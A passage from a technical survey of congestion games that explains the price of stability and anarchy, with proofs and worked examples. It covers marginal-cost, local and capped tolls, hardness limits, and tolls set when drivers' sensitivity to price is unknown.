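| One for each unordered pair {i, j} | 45 | x | i and j in the good choice, the other eight in the bad choice |

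If everybody makes the good choice, each player's cost is 148.5 + 9 · 6.5 + 9 · 2 = 225. If everybody makes the bad choice, it is 9 · 6.5 + 36 · 8 = 346.5, or 1.54 times as much. Whichever choice a player has made, their cost rises by 13.5 for each other player who changes from good to bad. So the two choices always cost a player the same, and a tiny increase in the delay of the first kind of resource makes the bad choice strictly better.

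In larger games, the third kind has one resource for every group of m players instead of every pair. The ratio is highest when m is about 21% of N, and it approaches 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.577, as N grows.

A small toll would get players to make the good choice, which a proposal cannot do. The bad choice uses 36 of the resources in the third row and the good choice uses only 9, so a tiny toll on each of these resources makes the good choice better for everybody. This example does not show how well tolls work in general for finitely many players.

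### Closing the gap

Caragiannis, Flammini and colleagues (2006) announced in *Tight Bounds for Selfish and Greedy Load Balancing* that the price of stability for affine latency is exactly 1 + 1/√3, and Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) published the proof in the journal version. The proof uses the same two inequalities as Christodoulou and Koutsoupias but weights them unequally.

Give the potential inequality a weight of γ and the equilibrium condition a weight of 1 − γ. The earlier argument then becomes

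A ≤ ((1 − γ)/2)² · A + (1 + γ) · B,

which simplifies to A ≤ 4B/(3 − γ). With γ = 1, only the potential counts and the bound is 2. With γ = 1/2 it is 1.6. A smaller γ improves the bound further, as long as the inequality for whole numbers behind it remains true:

(1 − γ)xy + y − γx + γy² ≤ ((1 − γ)/2)²x² + (1 + γ)y².

As γ decreases, the inequality first fails at x = y = 1, where a resource has one player in each outcome. This case requires γ² + 6γ − 3 ≥ 0, so the smallest possible γ is 2√3 − 3, or about 0.464, which gives a bound of exactly 1 + 1/√3.

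The price of stability is lower still if each player uses only one resource, as when each job runs on one server. Caragiannis and colleagues proved in 2006 that it is then 4/3, although the worst equilibrium can still cost 5/2 times the optimum. Comparing potentials is not enough to prove this, because some of these games have equilibria that have a lower potential than the optimum but cost more than 4/3 times as much. The proof instead starts from the optimum and repeatedly moves a job that would gain by switching servers, always choosing one on the slowest server that has such a job. The equilibrium reached this way costs at most 4/3 times the optimum. The final step uses the inequality x² + y² − xy ≥ ¾x², which is also used to prove the 4/3 theorem for many small users.

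A game with two jobs and two servers can have a price of stability arbitrarily close to 4/3. With x jobs on a server, the delay is x on one server and slightly more than 2x on the other. The only equilibrium puts both jobs on the faster server, for a total cost of 4, while separating them costs just over 3.

| Players, with affine latency | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Many small users | 4/3 | 4/3 |
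| Equal players | 5/2 | 1.577 |
| Equal players who each use one resource | 5/2 | 4/3 |
| Players of different sizes | 2.618 | at most 2 |

Anshelevich and colleagues had found another case with a limit of 4/3, road networks in which all players start from the same place. In these networks, the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost is no higher than it is with many small users and the same class of latency functions, provided that the class contains the constant functions and xℓ(x) is convex for every ℓ in it. The best equilibrium also costs no more than the optimum for twice as many players.

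Demand may also be uncertain. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* (2019) studies games in which each player takes part only with probability p, and gives the exact price of stability with affine latency for every p.

### Steeper latency and players of different sizes

For equal players and polynomial latencies of degree 4, the best equilibrium costs at most 5 times the optimum, while the worst can cost up to 268 times the optimum. The price of stability grows in proportion to the degree d, so the upper bound of d + 1 has the right order of magnitude.

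With players of different sizes, Rosenthal's potential no longer exists. For affine latency there is a substitute, which Gairing gives as

Σₑ xₑℓₑ(xₑ) + Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_{e∈sᵢ} ℓₑ(wᵢ),

where wᵢ is the size of player i. The first sum is the social cost. The second is what the players would bear if each had the network alone, which cannot be more than the social cost. The whole expression therefore lies between one and two times the social cost, and the potential method again gives a bound of 2.

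No such function exists for steeper latencies. Before 2018, the known bounds on the price of stability were a lower one proportional to d and an upper one equal to the price of anarchy, Φ_dᵈ⁺¹, where Φ_d solves (Φ_d + 1)ᵈ = Φ_dᵈ⁺¹. Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games*, showed that the truth is close to the upper one. For degree 9 and above, the price of stability is at least

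(β_d · Φ_d)ᵈ⁺¹,

where β_d is at least 0.38 and tends to 1/2 as d grows.

In their game, each player is larger than the one before by a factor of 1 + 1/Φ_d. Player i can use either resource i or the next few resources after it. The optimum puts every player on their own resource. The first few players' own resources are so slow that these players leave whatever the others do. They move onto the resources of later players, who then find it better to leave too, and this continues through the remaining players. In the resulting equilibrium, each resource carries several smaller players whose combined size is β_d · Φ_d times that of the player who left it, so the social cost grows by that factor to the power d + 1. Since each player's decision depends only on smaller players having already left, this is the only equilibrium, even if players may randomise or follow a mediator.

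At degree 10, players of equal size always have an equilibrium that costs at most 11 times the optimum. When players differ in size, the best equilibrium can cost more than 4,700 times the optimum, and the worst about 120 million times. These last two ratios both grow faster than any exponential function of the degree.

Limiting each player to a single resource does not prevent this, as it did for affine latency. Christodoulou and colleagues let each player choose between two neighbouring machines. Small players displace larger ones until the largest moves to a very slow machine, and the only equilibrium costs up to

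2ᵈ⁺¹ · dᵈ / (d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹

times the optimum. This is 72 at degree 10, and it exceeds the limit of d + 1 for equal players from degree 6 onwards.

### Proposals that players almost want to keep

A planner can propose better outcomes if players accept a cost of up to α times what they could get by switching. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, found exactly how much this helps when there are many small users. For players of equal size and polynomial costs of degree d, Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues proved that the best such outcome costs at most (d + 1)/α times the optimum. At α = d + 1, the optimum is itself such an outcome, even when players differ in size.

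That is a lot of patience to expect. At degree 4, the usual one for roads, a planner who proposed the optimum might be asking some drivers to accept five times the delay they could have. A moderate tolerance is not enough when sizes differ widely, because with a single machine per player the ratio can still reach

(1 + 1/α)ᵈ⁺¹ / (e(d + 1)).

The ratio stays polynomial in d only if α grows almost linearly with d. If the largest player is not much bigger than the smallest, a constant α is enough for an outcome that costs at most (d + 3)/2 times the optimum.

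## From 2006: tolls for finitely many players

With finitely many players, an equilibrium can cost up to 5/2 times the optimum if latencies are affine, and far more if they are steeper. Tolls reduce this gap but cannot always close it. The marginal-cost toll, which closes the gap when there are many small users, can make the worst equilibrium worse when there are finitely many players, so since 2006 researchers have looked for better tolls. For affine latencies, the best tolls guarantee a ratio of 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller ratio, even if it dictates every player's choice.

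### Charging each player for the harm to the others

If x players use a resource and one of them leaves, the delay of each of the other x − 1 falls from ℓ(x) to ℓ(x − 1). The marginal-cost toll for finitely many players is therefore

τ(x) = (x − 1)(ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − 1)).

The version for small users, xℓ′(x), also charges players for delay that only they suffer. Fotakis and Spirakis (2008), in *Cost-Balancing Tolls for Atomic Network Congestion Games*, give an example where this matters. Two drivers choose between a fast road with delay x/2 and a slow one with delay, say, 1.2x. The total delay is 1.7 if they separate and 2 if they share the fast road. Without tolls they share it, because each has a delay of 1 there and would have 1.2 on the slow road. The small-user toll at the optimal loads is 0.5 on the fast road and 1.2 on the slow one, so sharing costs each driver 1.5, switching costs 2.4,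 and both stay on the fast road. With the toll τ(x), a driver alone on a road pays no toll. Sharing then costs 1.5 and switching costs 1.2, so one driver switches and the outcome is optimal.

The toll works in this example because it turns Rosenthal's potential function into the social cost. A player's full cost on a resource, delay plus toll, is

f(x) = ℓ(x) + τ(x) = xℓ(x) − (x − 1)ℓ(x − 1).

The potential of the tolled game adds up f(1) + f(2) + … + f(x) on each resource. This sum telescopes to xℓ(x), the resource's share of the social cost. The optimum therefore has the smallest potential, and no player can gain by leaving it. Singh observed in 2008 that marginal-cost tolls make the optimum an equilibrium in this sense, according to *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017). With these tolls the price of stability is 1, and no other local toll achieves that, according to *The Unintended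 Consequences of Minimizing the Price of Anarchy in Congestion Games* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2021).

### A worse worst case

The optimum need not be the only equilibrium. Suppose two towns each have one driver and their own direct road to the city. Each driver can also take two back roads to the other town and then its direct road. The drivers share no back roads, and the delay on every road equals the number of drivers on it.

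The total delay is 2 if both drivers go directly and 6 if both go the long way round, where each is alone on three roads. Without tolls, the long way round is not an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the direct road would share it and have a delay of 2 instead of 3. The marginal-cost toll adds 1 for sharing, which raises the cost of switching to 3, so neither driver gains by switching alone and the long way round becomes an equilibrium. Paccagnan and colleagues use an example with the same costs to show that marginal-cost tolls can lead to an equilibrium with three times the optimal cost.

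A factor of 3 is the worst possible for affine latency. Let x be the loads at an equilibrium and y the loads at the optimum. The full cost on a road with latency ax + b is a(2x − 1) + b, so the equilibrium conditions add up to

Σₑ [aₑ(2xₑ − 1)xₑ + bₑxₑ] ≤ Σₑ [aₑ(2xₑ + 1)yₑ + bₑyₑ].

Adding the social cost of the equilibrium to both sides and moving the left sum over gives

SC(x) ≤ Σₑ aₑ[xₑ² + (2xₑ + 1)yₑ − (2xₑ − 1)xₑ] + Σₑ bₑyₑ.

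The square bracket is at most 3yₑ², because 3y² minus the bracket equals

(x − y)(x − y − 1) + 2y(y − 1),

and neither product is negative for whole numbers. Hence SC(x) ≤ 3SC(y).

With two drivers in each town, taking the long way round is no longer an equilibrium under the same toll. Each driver would bear a full cost of 3 on each of three roads, or 9 in total, but only 5 by going directly. In a fixed network, marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of players grows. The factor of 3 persists in large games only if the network grows too, so that each resource still has just a few players.

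### Tolls built around the optimum

Ioannis Caragiannis, Christos Kaklamanis and Panagiotis Kanellopoulos began the search for better tolls in 2006. They constructed a simple game in which the price of anarchy is at least 1.2 under any tolls, so the theorem for small users cannot fully carry over to finitely many players. They also found fixed global tolls that guarantee a price of anarchy of at most 2 for affine latency, even if players randomise or differ in size.

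A short proof gives the same factor. Charge a fixed toll of aₑyₑ on each road, where yₑ is its optimal load. The equilibrium conditions then add up to

Σₑ [aₑxₑ(xₑ + yₑ) + bₑxₑ] ≤ Σₑ [aₑyₑ(xₑ + 1 + yₑ) + bₑyₑ].

The products aₑxₑyₑ appear on both sides and cancel. Without tolls, the proof needed the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality or a whole-number inequality to control them. What remains is

SC(x) ≤ Σₑ [aₑ(yₑ² + yₑ) + bₑyₑ] ≤ 2SC(y).

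This toll is the fixed marginal-cost toll from the theory of small users. It does not produce the optimum in the example with the fast and slow roads, but it has a better worst case than the toll that does.

Fotakis and Spirakis asked when tolls can leave the optimum as the only equilibrium. They studied players of equal size who all travel from the same start to the same destination, with any latency functions that never decrease. At the optimal loads, their cost-balancing tolls give every route along roads in use the same total of delay and toll, and no other route a lower total. One way to set them is to find the slowest route in use to each junction and charge players on quicker routes for the time they save. A player who switches can only add to the load on the new route, so the optimum is an equilibrium. In any equilibrium, no player pays more in tolls than the delay on the slowest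 route in the optimum.

With strictly increasing latencies on parallel roads, cost-balancing tolls make the optimum the only equilibrium. At the optimum, every road in use costs L, toll included, and every other road costs at least L even when empty. In any other pattern of traffic, at least one road has more players than at the optimum and at least one has fewer. A player on a road with more has a cost above L and could reduce it to L or less by moving to a road with fewer. Fotakis and Spirakis extend this result to all series-parallel networks, which consist of roads joined end to end or side by side. On other networks, cost-balancing tolls can leave bad equilibria even if latencies are linear.

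Deciding whether a game needs tolls can be computationally hard. Fotakis and Spirakis proved that, even with only two players and linear latency on a series-parallel network, it is NP-hard to distinguish games whose only equilibrium is optimal from games that also have another equilibrium with cost at least 6/5 of the optimum.

*On the Existence of Optimal Taxes for Network Congestion Games* proves that, even when players value time differently, some tolls make an optimal outcome an equilibrium if all players start from the same place. But on some parallel roads with linear latency, every choice of tolls also leaves a worse equilibrium. If the players are identical, tolls can make every equilibrium on parallel roads optimal.

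### Fixed local tolls

An authority that bases tolls on the optimum must know every player's possible routes. A local toll depends only on the latency function of its own road, so it remains valid when drivers change destinations or a new road opens.

Even a fixed local toll helps. In the three-player game with ratio 5/2, each player uses three machines at equilibrium and two at the optimum. At equilibrium a player's cost is 5, and switching to the two machines would also cost 5, so a toll of any size on every machine makes switching better. But if the toll is too high, players crowd onto a few resources to avoid paying for more. Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos found that the best toll of this kind limits the ratio to 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.155.

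The toll that achieves this on a road with latency ax + b is (√3/2)a, or about 0.866a. To prove the bound, add up the equilibrium conditions as before and multiply them by ν = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.536. With ρ = 2√3 − 3 ≈ 0.464, it is then enough to show that

y² − ρx² + ν[x(x + √3/2) − y(x + 1 + √3/2)] ≥ 0

for all whole numbers x and y. With w = y − (2 − √3)x, the left side equals

w(w − 1) + (3√3 − 5)x ≈ w(w − 1) + 0.196x.

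Since w(w − 1) is at least −1/4, the sum is positive for x ≥ 2. For x = 0 it is y(y − 1), and for x = 1 it is zero at y = 1 and positive otherwise. The constant delays satisfy a similar inequality because ν lies between ρ and 1. Therefore SC(x) ≤ SC(y)/ρ, where 1/ρ = 1 + 2/√3.

For quadratic latency ax², Paccagnan and colleagues found that the best fixed local toll is 3a, with a ratio of 16/3. Two games show why the toll must be exactly 3a. In both, the players share a ring of roads with latency x², and each player also has a private road.

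| | Three players | Eight players |
|---|---|---|
| Shared roads | 3 | 8 |
| Delay on each private road | 0.5x² | 32.5x² |
| Equilibrium choice | 2 shared roads | 6 shared roads |
| Optimal choice | the other shared road and the private road | the other 2 shared roads and the private road |
| Player's cost at equilibrium, with tolls | 14 | 234 |
| Player's cost after switching alone, with tolls | 14 | 234 |
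| Total delay at equilibrium | 24 | 1,728 |
| Total delay at the optimum | 4.5 | 324 |

Both ratios are 16/3. With a lower toll, the three players strictly prefer the bad choice, so making their private roads slightly faster would raise the ratio without breaking the equilibrium. With a higher toll, the same is true of the eight players.

### Finding the best local toll

The toll can also vary with the number of players on the road, so an authority must choose full costs f(1), f(2), f(3), … for each latency function. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses a linear program to compute the price of anarchy of a given toll, such as the marginal-cost toll. Paccagnan and colleagues extended the method to compute the toll as well.

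The program rests on one inequality, which generalises the proofs above. Suppose that f never decreases and that, for all whole numbers x and y,

yℓ(y) − ρ·xℓ(x) + x·f(x) − y·f(x + 1) ≥ 0.

Let x be each resource's equilibrium load and y its optimal load, and sum the inequality over all resources. The last two terms sum to at most zero, because no player gains by switching to their optimal choice. So SC(y) ≥ ρ·SC(x), and the price of anarchy is at most 1/ρ. The inequality is linear in ρ and in the values of f, so a linear program can find the f with the largest ρ. When the number of players is limited to n, slightly weaker conditions suffice for x + y > n, because some players must then use the resource in both outcomes.

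For ℓ(x) = x, the constraints bound f one load at a time. Taking x = 0 and y = 1 gives f(1) ≤ 1. Taking x = y = 1 then gives f(2) ≤ 2 − ρ, and each value of f limits the next. The case y = 0 requires f(x) ≥ ρx. If ρ is too large, the upper bounds eventually fall below this lower bound. The largest ρ that avoids this is about 0.497, which gives a ratio of 2.012.

The resulting values of f are 1, 1.50, 2.02, 2.58 and 3.19 for one to five players. Most of these are below the delay itself, so they would require subsidies. But multiplying all the full costs by the same number changes nobody's choice, and multiplying them by 2.012 turns the subsidies into tolls. On a road with latency ax + b, the toll for one to five players is then

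1.01a, 1.02a, 1.06a, 1.19a and 1.41a.

Unlike the marginal-cost toll, which is 0, a, 2a, 3a and 4a for one to five drivers, this toll applies even to a driver who is alone on the road, which raises the cost of detours. In the game with the two towns, the long way round now costs each driver 6.04, while switching back to the direct road would cost 3.02, so the bad equilibrium disappears.

For polynomials, the program only needs to be solved once for each power of x, because the best toll for a combination such as 2x² + 3x is the same combination of the best tolls for x² and x. Solving the program for 40 players gives tolls for any number of players that are optimal to about five decimal places, at least up to degree 3.

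Paccagnan and colleagues also proved that the bound is exact. The solution of the program's dual gives the amount of each kind of resource in a worst-case game. Arranging these resources in rings, as in the games with three and eight players, produces a game that reaches the bound, or games that come arbitrarily close to it.

| Toll | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
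| Global | 2 | 5 | 15 | 52 |
| Best local | 2.012 | 5.101 | 15.551 | 55.452 |
| Best fixed local | 2.15 | 5.33 | 18.36 | 89.41 |
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 41.54 | 267.64 |
| Marginal-cost | 3.00 | 13.00 | 57.36 | 391.00 |

*Dynamic taxes for polynomial congestion games* (Bilò and Vinci, 2019) extends the work of Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and Kanellopoulos to polynomial latency and is the source of the table's global tolls for degree 2 and above. Local tolls are less than 1% worse than global ones at degree 1 and about 7% worse at degree 4. Fixed local tolls do nearly as well up to degree 2, but not at higher degrees.

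Without tolls, 2.012 is also the exact limit for jobs that each choose one of several identical machines. Local tolls cannot lower this limit, because identical machines get identical tolls. If the full cost never falls as load rises, a job that cannot find a machine with a shorter delay cannot find one with a lower full cost either. No local toll can therefore guarantee less than 2.012 for affine latency in general.

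### The price of a better worst case

Paccagnan and colleagues left open how the best local toll affects the best equilibrium. The game with two drivers and two roads with delays x/2 and 1.2x suggests that the toll may not improve it. Under the best local toll, two drivers who share the fast road each bear 1.51 in delay plus toll, and a driver alone on the slow road bears 2.41. Sharing the fast road is the only equilibrium, so the toll does not improve on the outcome without tolls. The marginal-cost toll made the optimum the only equilibrium in this game.

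Chandan and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. For any class of convex, nondecreasing latency functions, a local toll that minimises the price of anarchy has an equally high price of stability.

| Local toll, affine latency | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 1.577 |
| Best for the worst equilibrium | 2.012 | 2.012 |
| Marginal-cost | 3 | 1 |

An authority that can recommend a route to each driver, and expects drivers to start from that recommendation, should prefer the marginal-cost toll. If it can't influence which equilibrium the drivers reach, the best local toll gives the stronger guarantee. Chandan and colleagues found that, for affine and quadratic latency, some local tolls lower both ratios compared with no toll, so having no toll is not a sensible compromise.

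### A limit for every efficient method

The global tolls reach 2, 5, 15 and 52. In Paccagnan and Gairing (2021), in *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation*, these numbers turn out to be a limit on any efficient way of reducing the social cost. Suppose that a planner controls all the players and only has to compute a good outcome. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio below

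ρ = max over x ≥ 1 of E[P·ℓ(P)] / (x·ℓ(x)),

where x is a whole number and P is a random number from the Poisson distribution with mean x. This distribution describes how many events occur when there are many independent chances, each of them small. It takes the value i with probability e^(−x)xⁱ/i!.

The randomness comes from players who fail to coordinate. Take four resources with latency ℓ(x) = x and two players, who each choose a pair of resources from one of two rows:

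- Row 1 offers {1, 2} and {3, 4}.
- Row 2 offers {1, 3} and {2, 4}.

Each player can take only one particular pair from each row, and the two players never have the same pair. If they choose the same row, every resource has one player and the cost is 4. If they choose different rows, their pairs overlap in one resource. That resource has two players, two others have one and the last has none, so the cost is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6.

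With h players and larger tables, when the players choose different rows, their blocks overlap as if each player had picked each resource at random with probability 1/h. The average cost per resource is then 2 − 1/h, compared with 1 if all players choose the same row. As h grows, the load on a resource approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1, and the ratio of the two costs approaches 2.

Paccagnan and Gairing link many such tables, so that each player's single decision fixes their row in several tables. Whether the players can agree in all the tables then depends on a puzzle called label cover. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which everyone can agree from puzzles in which almost no two players in a table can. An algorithm that guaranteed a ratio below ρ would distinguish them.

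For powers of x, the factor follows from the moments of the Poisson distribution:

- For ℓ(x) = x, E[P²] = x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 1/x.
- For ℓ(x) = x², E[P³] = x³ + 3x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 3/x + 1/x².
- For ℓ(x) = x³, E[P⁴] = x⁴ + 6x³ + 7x² + x, so the ratio is 1 + 6/x + 7/x² + 1/x³.

All three are largest at x = 1, where they equal 2, 5 and 15. These are Bell numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups. Three objects, for example, can be divided in five ways. The same numbers appeared, for the same reason, as limits in the game of jobs and machines that Awerbuch and colleagues constructed. With four groups of machines, that game has 6, 6, 3 and 1 machines with 0, 1, 2 and 3 jobs, which are the proportions of a Poisson distribution with mean 1.

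### Computing tolls that reach the limit

Paccagnan and Gairing also found tolls whose price of anarchy matches this limit, for all nondecreasing latency functions for which xℓ(x) is convex. The optimal loads are hard to compute, so the tolls use the solution of an easier problem, in which each player may split themselves between strategies in any proportions. The load vₑ on resource e therefore need not be a whole number, and the resource costs pₑ(vₑ) = E[P·ℓₑ(P)], where P has a Poisson distribution with mean vₑ. Minimising the sum of these costs is a convex problem, which standard algorithms solve efficiently to any accuracy.

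The tolls are chosen so that the full cost f on each resource satisfies

xℓ(x) − x·f(x) + v·f(x + 1) = p(v) for every x ≥ 0.

Setting x = 0 gives f(1) = p(v)/v, and each value then determines the next. For latency ax + b, the result is f(x) = ax + b + av, so the toll is a fixed charge of av. This is the earlier global toll with v in place of the optimal load. For latency x², the toll is v² + (x + 2)v, which grows with the number of players.

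The proof compares an equilibrium with the split solution instead of the optimum. No player gains by switching to a strategy drawn at random in the proportions of their own split, so Σₑ xₑfₑ(xₑ) ≤ Σₑ vₑfₑ(xₑ + 1). Therefore

SC(x) ≤ Σₑ [xₑℓₑ(xₑ) − xₑfₑ(xₑ) + vₑfₑ(xₑ + 1)] = Σₑ pₑ(vₑ) ≤ Σₑ pₑ(yₑ) ≤ ρ·SC(y).

The equality follows from the rule for the tolls. The next step holds because v minimises the sum over options that include the optimal loads y. The last step applies the definition of ρ, using its largest value over the latency functions in the class.

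The bound also covers coarse correlated equilibria, so it applies to players who learn by repeating the game. The planner can therefore use an algorithm that simulates such players under the tolls and keeps the lowest-cost outcome that occurs. No efficient algorithm has a better guarantee, so in the worst case an authority that can only set tolls does as well as one that controls every player.

At degree 4, the best equilibrium without tolls costs at most 5 times the optimum, but no efficient algorithm can guarantee an outcome that costs less than 52 times the optimum unless P = NP.

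The limit is much lower if most of the delay does not depend on traffic. For latency ax + b, it is 1 plus the largest value of a/(a + b) over all roads. If a is at most a tenth of b on every road, the limit is at most about 1.09.

Paccagnan and Gairing left open which tolls are best for players of different sizes. *Fair Interventions in Weighted Congestion Games* (2023) gives an answer for interventions that meet its definition of fairness. No fair intervention can lower the price of anarchy below a certain factor, however much computation it uses, and an efficiently computable fair toll achieves that factor.

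### Equilibria that players barely prefer

In every worst case in this section, each player's cost would stay the same if they alone switched from their equilibrium choice to their choice in the optimum. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, proved that this holds in any game that reaches the price of anarchy, with or without local tolls.

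Hill and colleagues measure how far a game is from this situation by its stability margin S. To compute S, add up what the players would lose if each switched alone to their optimal choice, and divide the total by the social cost of the equilibrium. Without tolls, a smoothness proof from 2023 by Seaton and Brown already gave a bound that falls with S:

λ / (1 − μ + S).

For equal players and affine latency, this bound is 5/(2 + 3S), which equals 2.5 at S = 0, 2.17 at S = 0.1 and 1 at S = 1. Hill and colleagues add the stability margin to the linear program as an extra condition, which extends the bound to games with local tolls and improves on the 2023 formula for some values of S. They computed the bound for eight players and cubic latency with no toll, the best local toll, the best fixed local toll and the marginal-cost toll. In all four cases, it falls as S rises from 0 to 1.

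They conclude that worst-case equilibria are probably rare, and that players could escape them by choosing at random between options that cost them the same. The three-player game that reaches 5/2 supports the second point, because player 1 can switch to the optimal choice at no extra cost, and player 2 can then save 2 by doing the same.

But an equilibrium can be nearly as bad even when no player is indifferent. If each player's optimal choice in that game also includes a private machine with a delay of 0.1, every player strictly prefers the bad equilibrium, and its cost is still 2.38 times the optimum. The stability margin is only 0.02, so a small toll can easily upset the equilibrium, but without a toll the players will stay where they are.

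## From 2013: tolls set with incomplete information

The optimal tolls described so far depend on how each road slows down with traffic, how many people travel between which places, and how strongly each of them dislikes paying, and an authority may not know all of this. A toll of xℓ′(x) works for any demand, but the authority still has to convert minutes into money at the users' own rate, which is harder to measure than the roads are. Since 2013 the engineers Philip Brown and Jason Marden, later joined by Bryce Ferguson, have worked out how much tolls can still guarantee in nonatomic games when some of this information is missing.

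### A wrong guess on Pigou's roads

A user's sensitivity s is the α of Cole and colleagues, the time that one unit of money is worth to them, so a road with delay ℓ and toll τ costs them ℓ + sτ. Put a toll of κx on Pigou's narrow road, where x is the load, and let all drivers have the same s. They spread out until (1 + κs)x = 1, so the load is 1/(1 + κs) and the total delay is

1 − κs/(1 + κs)².

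The total delay is smallest, at 3/4, when κs = 1, so an authority that believes s is 1 charges a toll of x. If s is really 3, a quarter of the drivers use the narrow road, and if s is 1/3, three quarters do. The total delay is 0.81 in both cases. If the authority's estimate is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the total delay is 0.92, and two thirds of the possible reduction is lost.

A fixed toll of 1/2 does worse if drivers are more sensitive to tolls than expected. The load on the narrow road is 1 − s/2, so the road is already empty at s = 2 and the total delay is back at 1. A toll that rises with traffic reduces this error because it falls as drivers leave the road.

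### Hedging between two extremes

Suppose the authority knows only that sensitivities lie between S_L and S_U. On Pigou's roads, the saving κs/(1 + κs)² is the same for κs as for 1/(κs), so the two extremes are equally bad when κS_L = 1/(κS_U). This gives

κ = 1/√(S_L·S_U),

and with q = S_L/S_U, the ratio of equilibrium to optimal cost is at most

(4/3) · (1 − √q/(1 + √q)²).

*Social Coordination in Unknown Price-Sensitive Populations* (Brown and Marden, 2013) proved this for affine networks with one origin and one destination, where all users share one unknown sensitivity. The proof requires every route to carry traffic without tolls and to keep carrying it as demand grows, which rules out Braess's network. *The Robustness of Marginal-Cost Taxes in Affine Congestion Games* (Brown and Marden, 2017) let sensitivities differ between users, but only on parallel roads. Mixed populations are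 no worse than uniform ones there. With two roads, a mixed population produces a load between those of the two extreme uniform populations, and total delay is a parabola in the load, so its highest value in that range is at one end.

For sensitivities between 1 and 10, κ is 0.316. The load on the narrow road is 0.76 if every driver has sensitivity 1 and 0.24 if every driver has sensitivity 10. The total delay is 0.817 in both cases, 1.09 times the optimum. (The 2013 paper prints 1.083, which does not match its own formula.)

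Tolls can increase the total delay if the condition that every road carries traffic without tolls is not met. If the wide road took 1.5 instead of 1, nobody would use it when there was no toll, and the total delay would be 1. With a toll of 0.316x and a sensitivity of 10, almost two thirds of the drivers would switch to it and the total delay would rise to 1.09. Brown and Marden suggest a prohibitive toll on such roads.

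### Very large tolls, and tolls under a cap

Brown and Marden (2018), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Robust Coordination in Congestion Games*, found a toll that requires no knowledge of the network, the demand or the sensitivities. It charges

κ(ℓ(x) + xℓ′(x))

on every road, with a large κ. A user's full cost on the road is then ℓ + κs(ℓ + xℓ′). Dividing by 1 + κs shows that the user behaves as if the cost were

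ℓ(x) + [κs/(1 + κs)] · xℓ′(x).

The fraction in brackets is close to 1 for every user if κ is large. With κ = 10, it is 0.91 for a sensitivity of 1 and 0.99 for a sensitivity of 10, so all users respond almost as they would to the correct marginal-cost toll. As κ grows, the ratio tends to 1 on every network with convex, nondecreasing and smooth latency functions, as long as no user's sensitivity is below some positive minimum. If all users have the same unknown sensitivity, and it is at least S_L, the ratio is at most 1 + 1/(κS_L) on any network.

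Moderate tolls often bring the equilibrium cost close to the optimum. Brown and Marden simulated 2,314 routing problems with latencies of degree 4, and with κ = 0.5 the equilibrium cost was within 1% of the optimum in three quarters of them. But the guarantee for all cases requires tolls with no upper limit, and very high tolls may lead people to stay at home if they can.

They therefore also looked for the best local toll that never exceeds a cap T. On parallel affine roads that all carry traffic without tolls, a road with latency ax + b should charge

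κ₁ax + κ₂b, where κ₂ = max{0, (κ₁²S_L·S_U − 1) / (S_L + S_U + 2κ₁S_L·S_U)}.

The authority raises κ₁ until the toll reaches T on a full road with the largest a and b in the class. Once κ₁ is at least 1/√(S_L·S_U), the ratio is at most

(4/3) · [1 − (1 + κ₁S_L)(q + κ₁S_L) / (1 + 2κ₁S_L + q)²].

With sensitivities from 1 to 10, a and b of at most 1, and a toll cap of 1, κ₁ = 0.8 and κ₂ = (6.4 − 1)/(11 + 16) = 0.2, which add up to the cap. On Pigou's roads, the narrow road charges 0.8x and the wide one 0.2. If all drivers have sensitivity 1, the narrow road's load settles at 2/3, where 1.8x = 1.2. If they all have sensitivity 10, it settles at 1/3, where 9x = 3. The total delay is 7/9 in both cases, which is 28/27 of the optimum.

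The wide road has a toll, even though traffic there never slows down, because the most sensitive drivers would otherwise leave the narrow road.

| Toll on narrow road | Toll on wide road | Narrow load, s = 1 | Narrow load, s = 10 | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 | 1 | 1.333 |
| 1/11, fixed | none | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.223 |
| 0.316x | none | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.090 |
| 0.8x | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.037 |
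| 20x | 10 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.001 |

The last row shows the universal toll with κ = 10. If tolls were capped at 1, the universal toll would be x on the narrow road and 1/2 on the wide one, and its worst ratio would be 1.083.

Brown and Marden proved that no other local toll has a lower worst-case ratio under the cap. A toll with a lower ratio would have to charge more on every road at every load, so it would exceed the cap on the road where their own toll already reaches it. The proof assumes that two roads in a row together charge the same as a single road with their combined latency.

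### Why fixed tolls are fragile

The fixed toll in the table is the best one for Pigou's roads. A toll t on the narrow road gives that road a load of 1 − st, and the lowest and highest sensitivities, S_L and S_U, lead to the same total cost when t = 1/(S_L + S_U). The ratio is then (4/3)(1 − q/(1 + q)²), with q in place of √q. Brown and Marden showed that no fixed toll can guarantee a lower ratio on parallel affine roads, even if the authority knows the whole network. A toll that varies with traffic gives the same guarantee with κ as low as 1/S_U.

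Fixed local tolls also fail if the authority knows the sensitivity but not the network. Suppose every driver has sensitivity 1, and the authority charges t on every road with delay x and u on every road with a constant delay of 1. On Pigou's roads, the equilibrium is optimal only if t − u = 1/2. If two such roads in a row replace the narrow road, a quarter of the drivers use them at the optimum, for a total delay of 1/2, so the tolls must satisfy 2t − u = 1/2. Both equations hold only if t = 0 and u = −1/2, which means paying drivers to take the constant road.

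### Paying drivers instead of charging them

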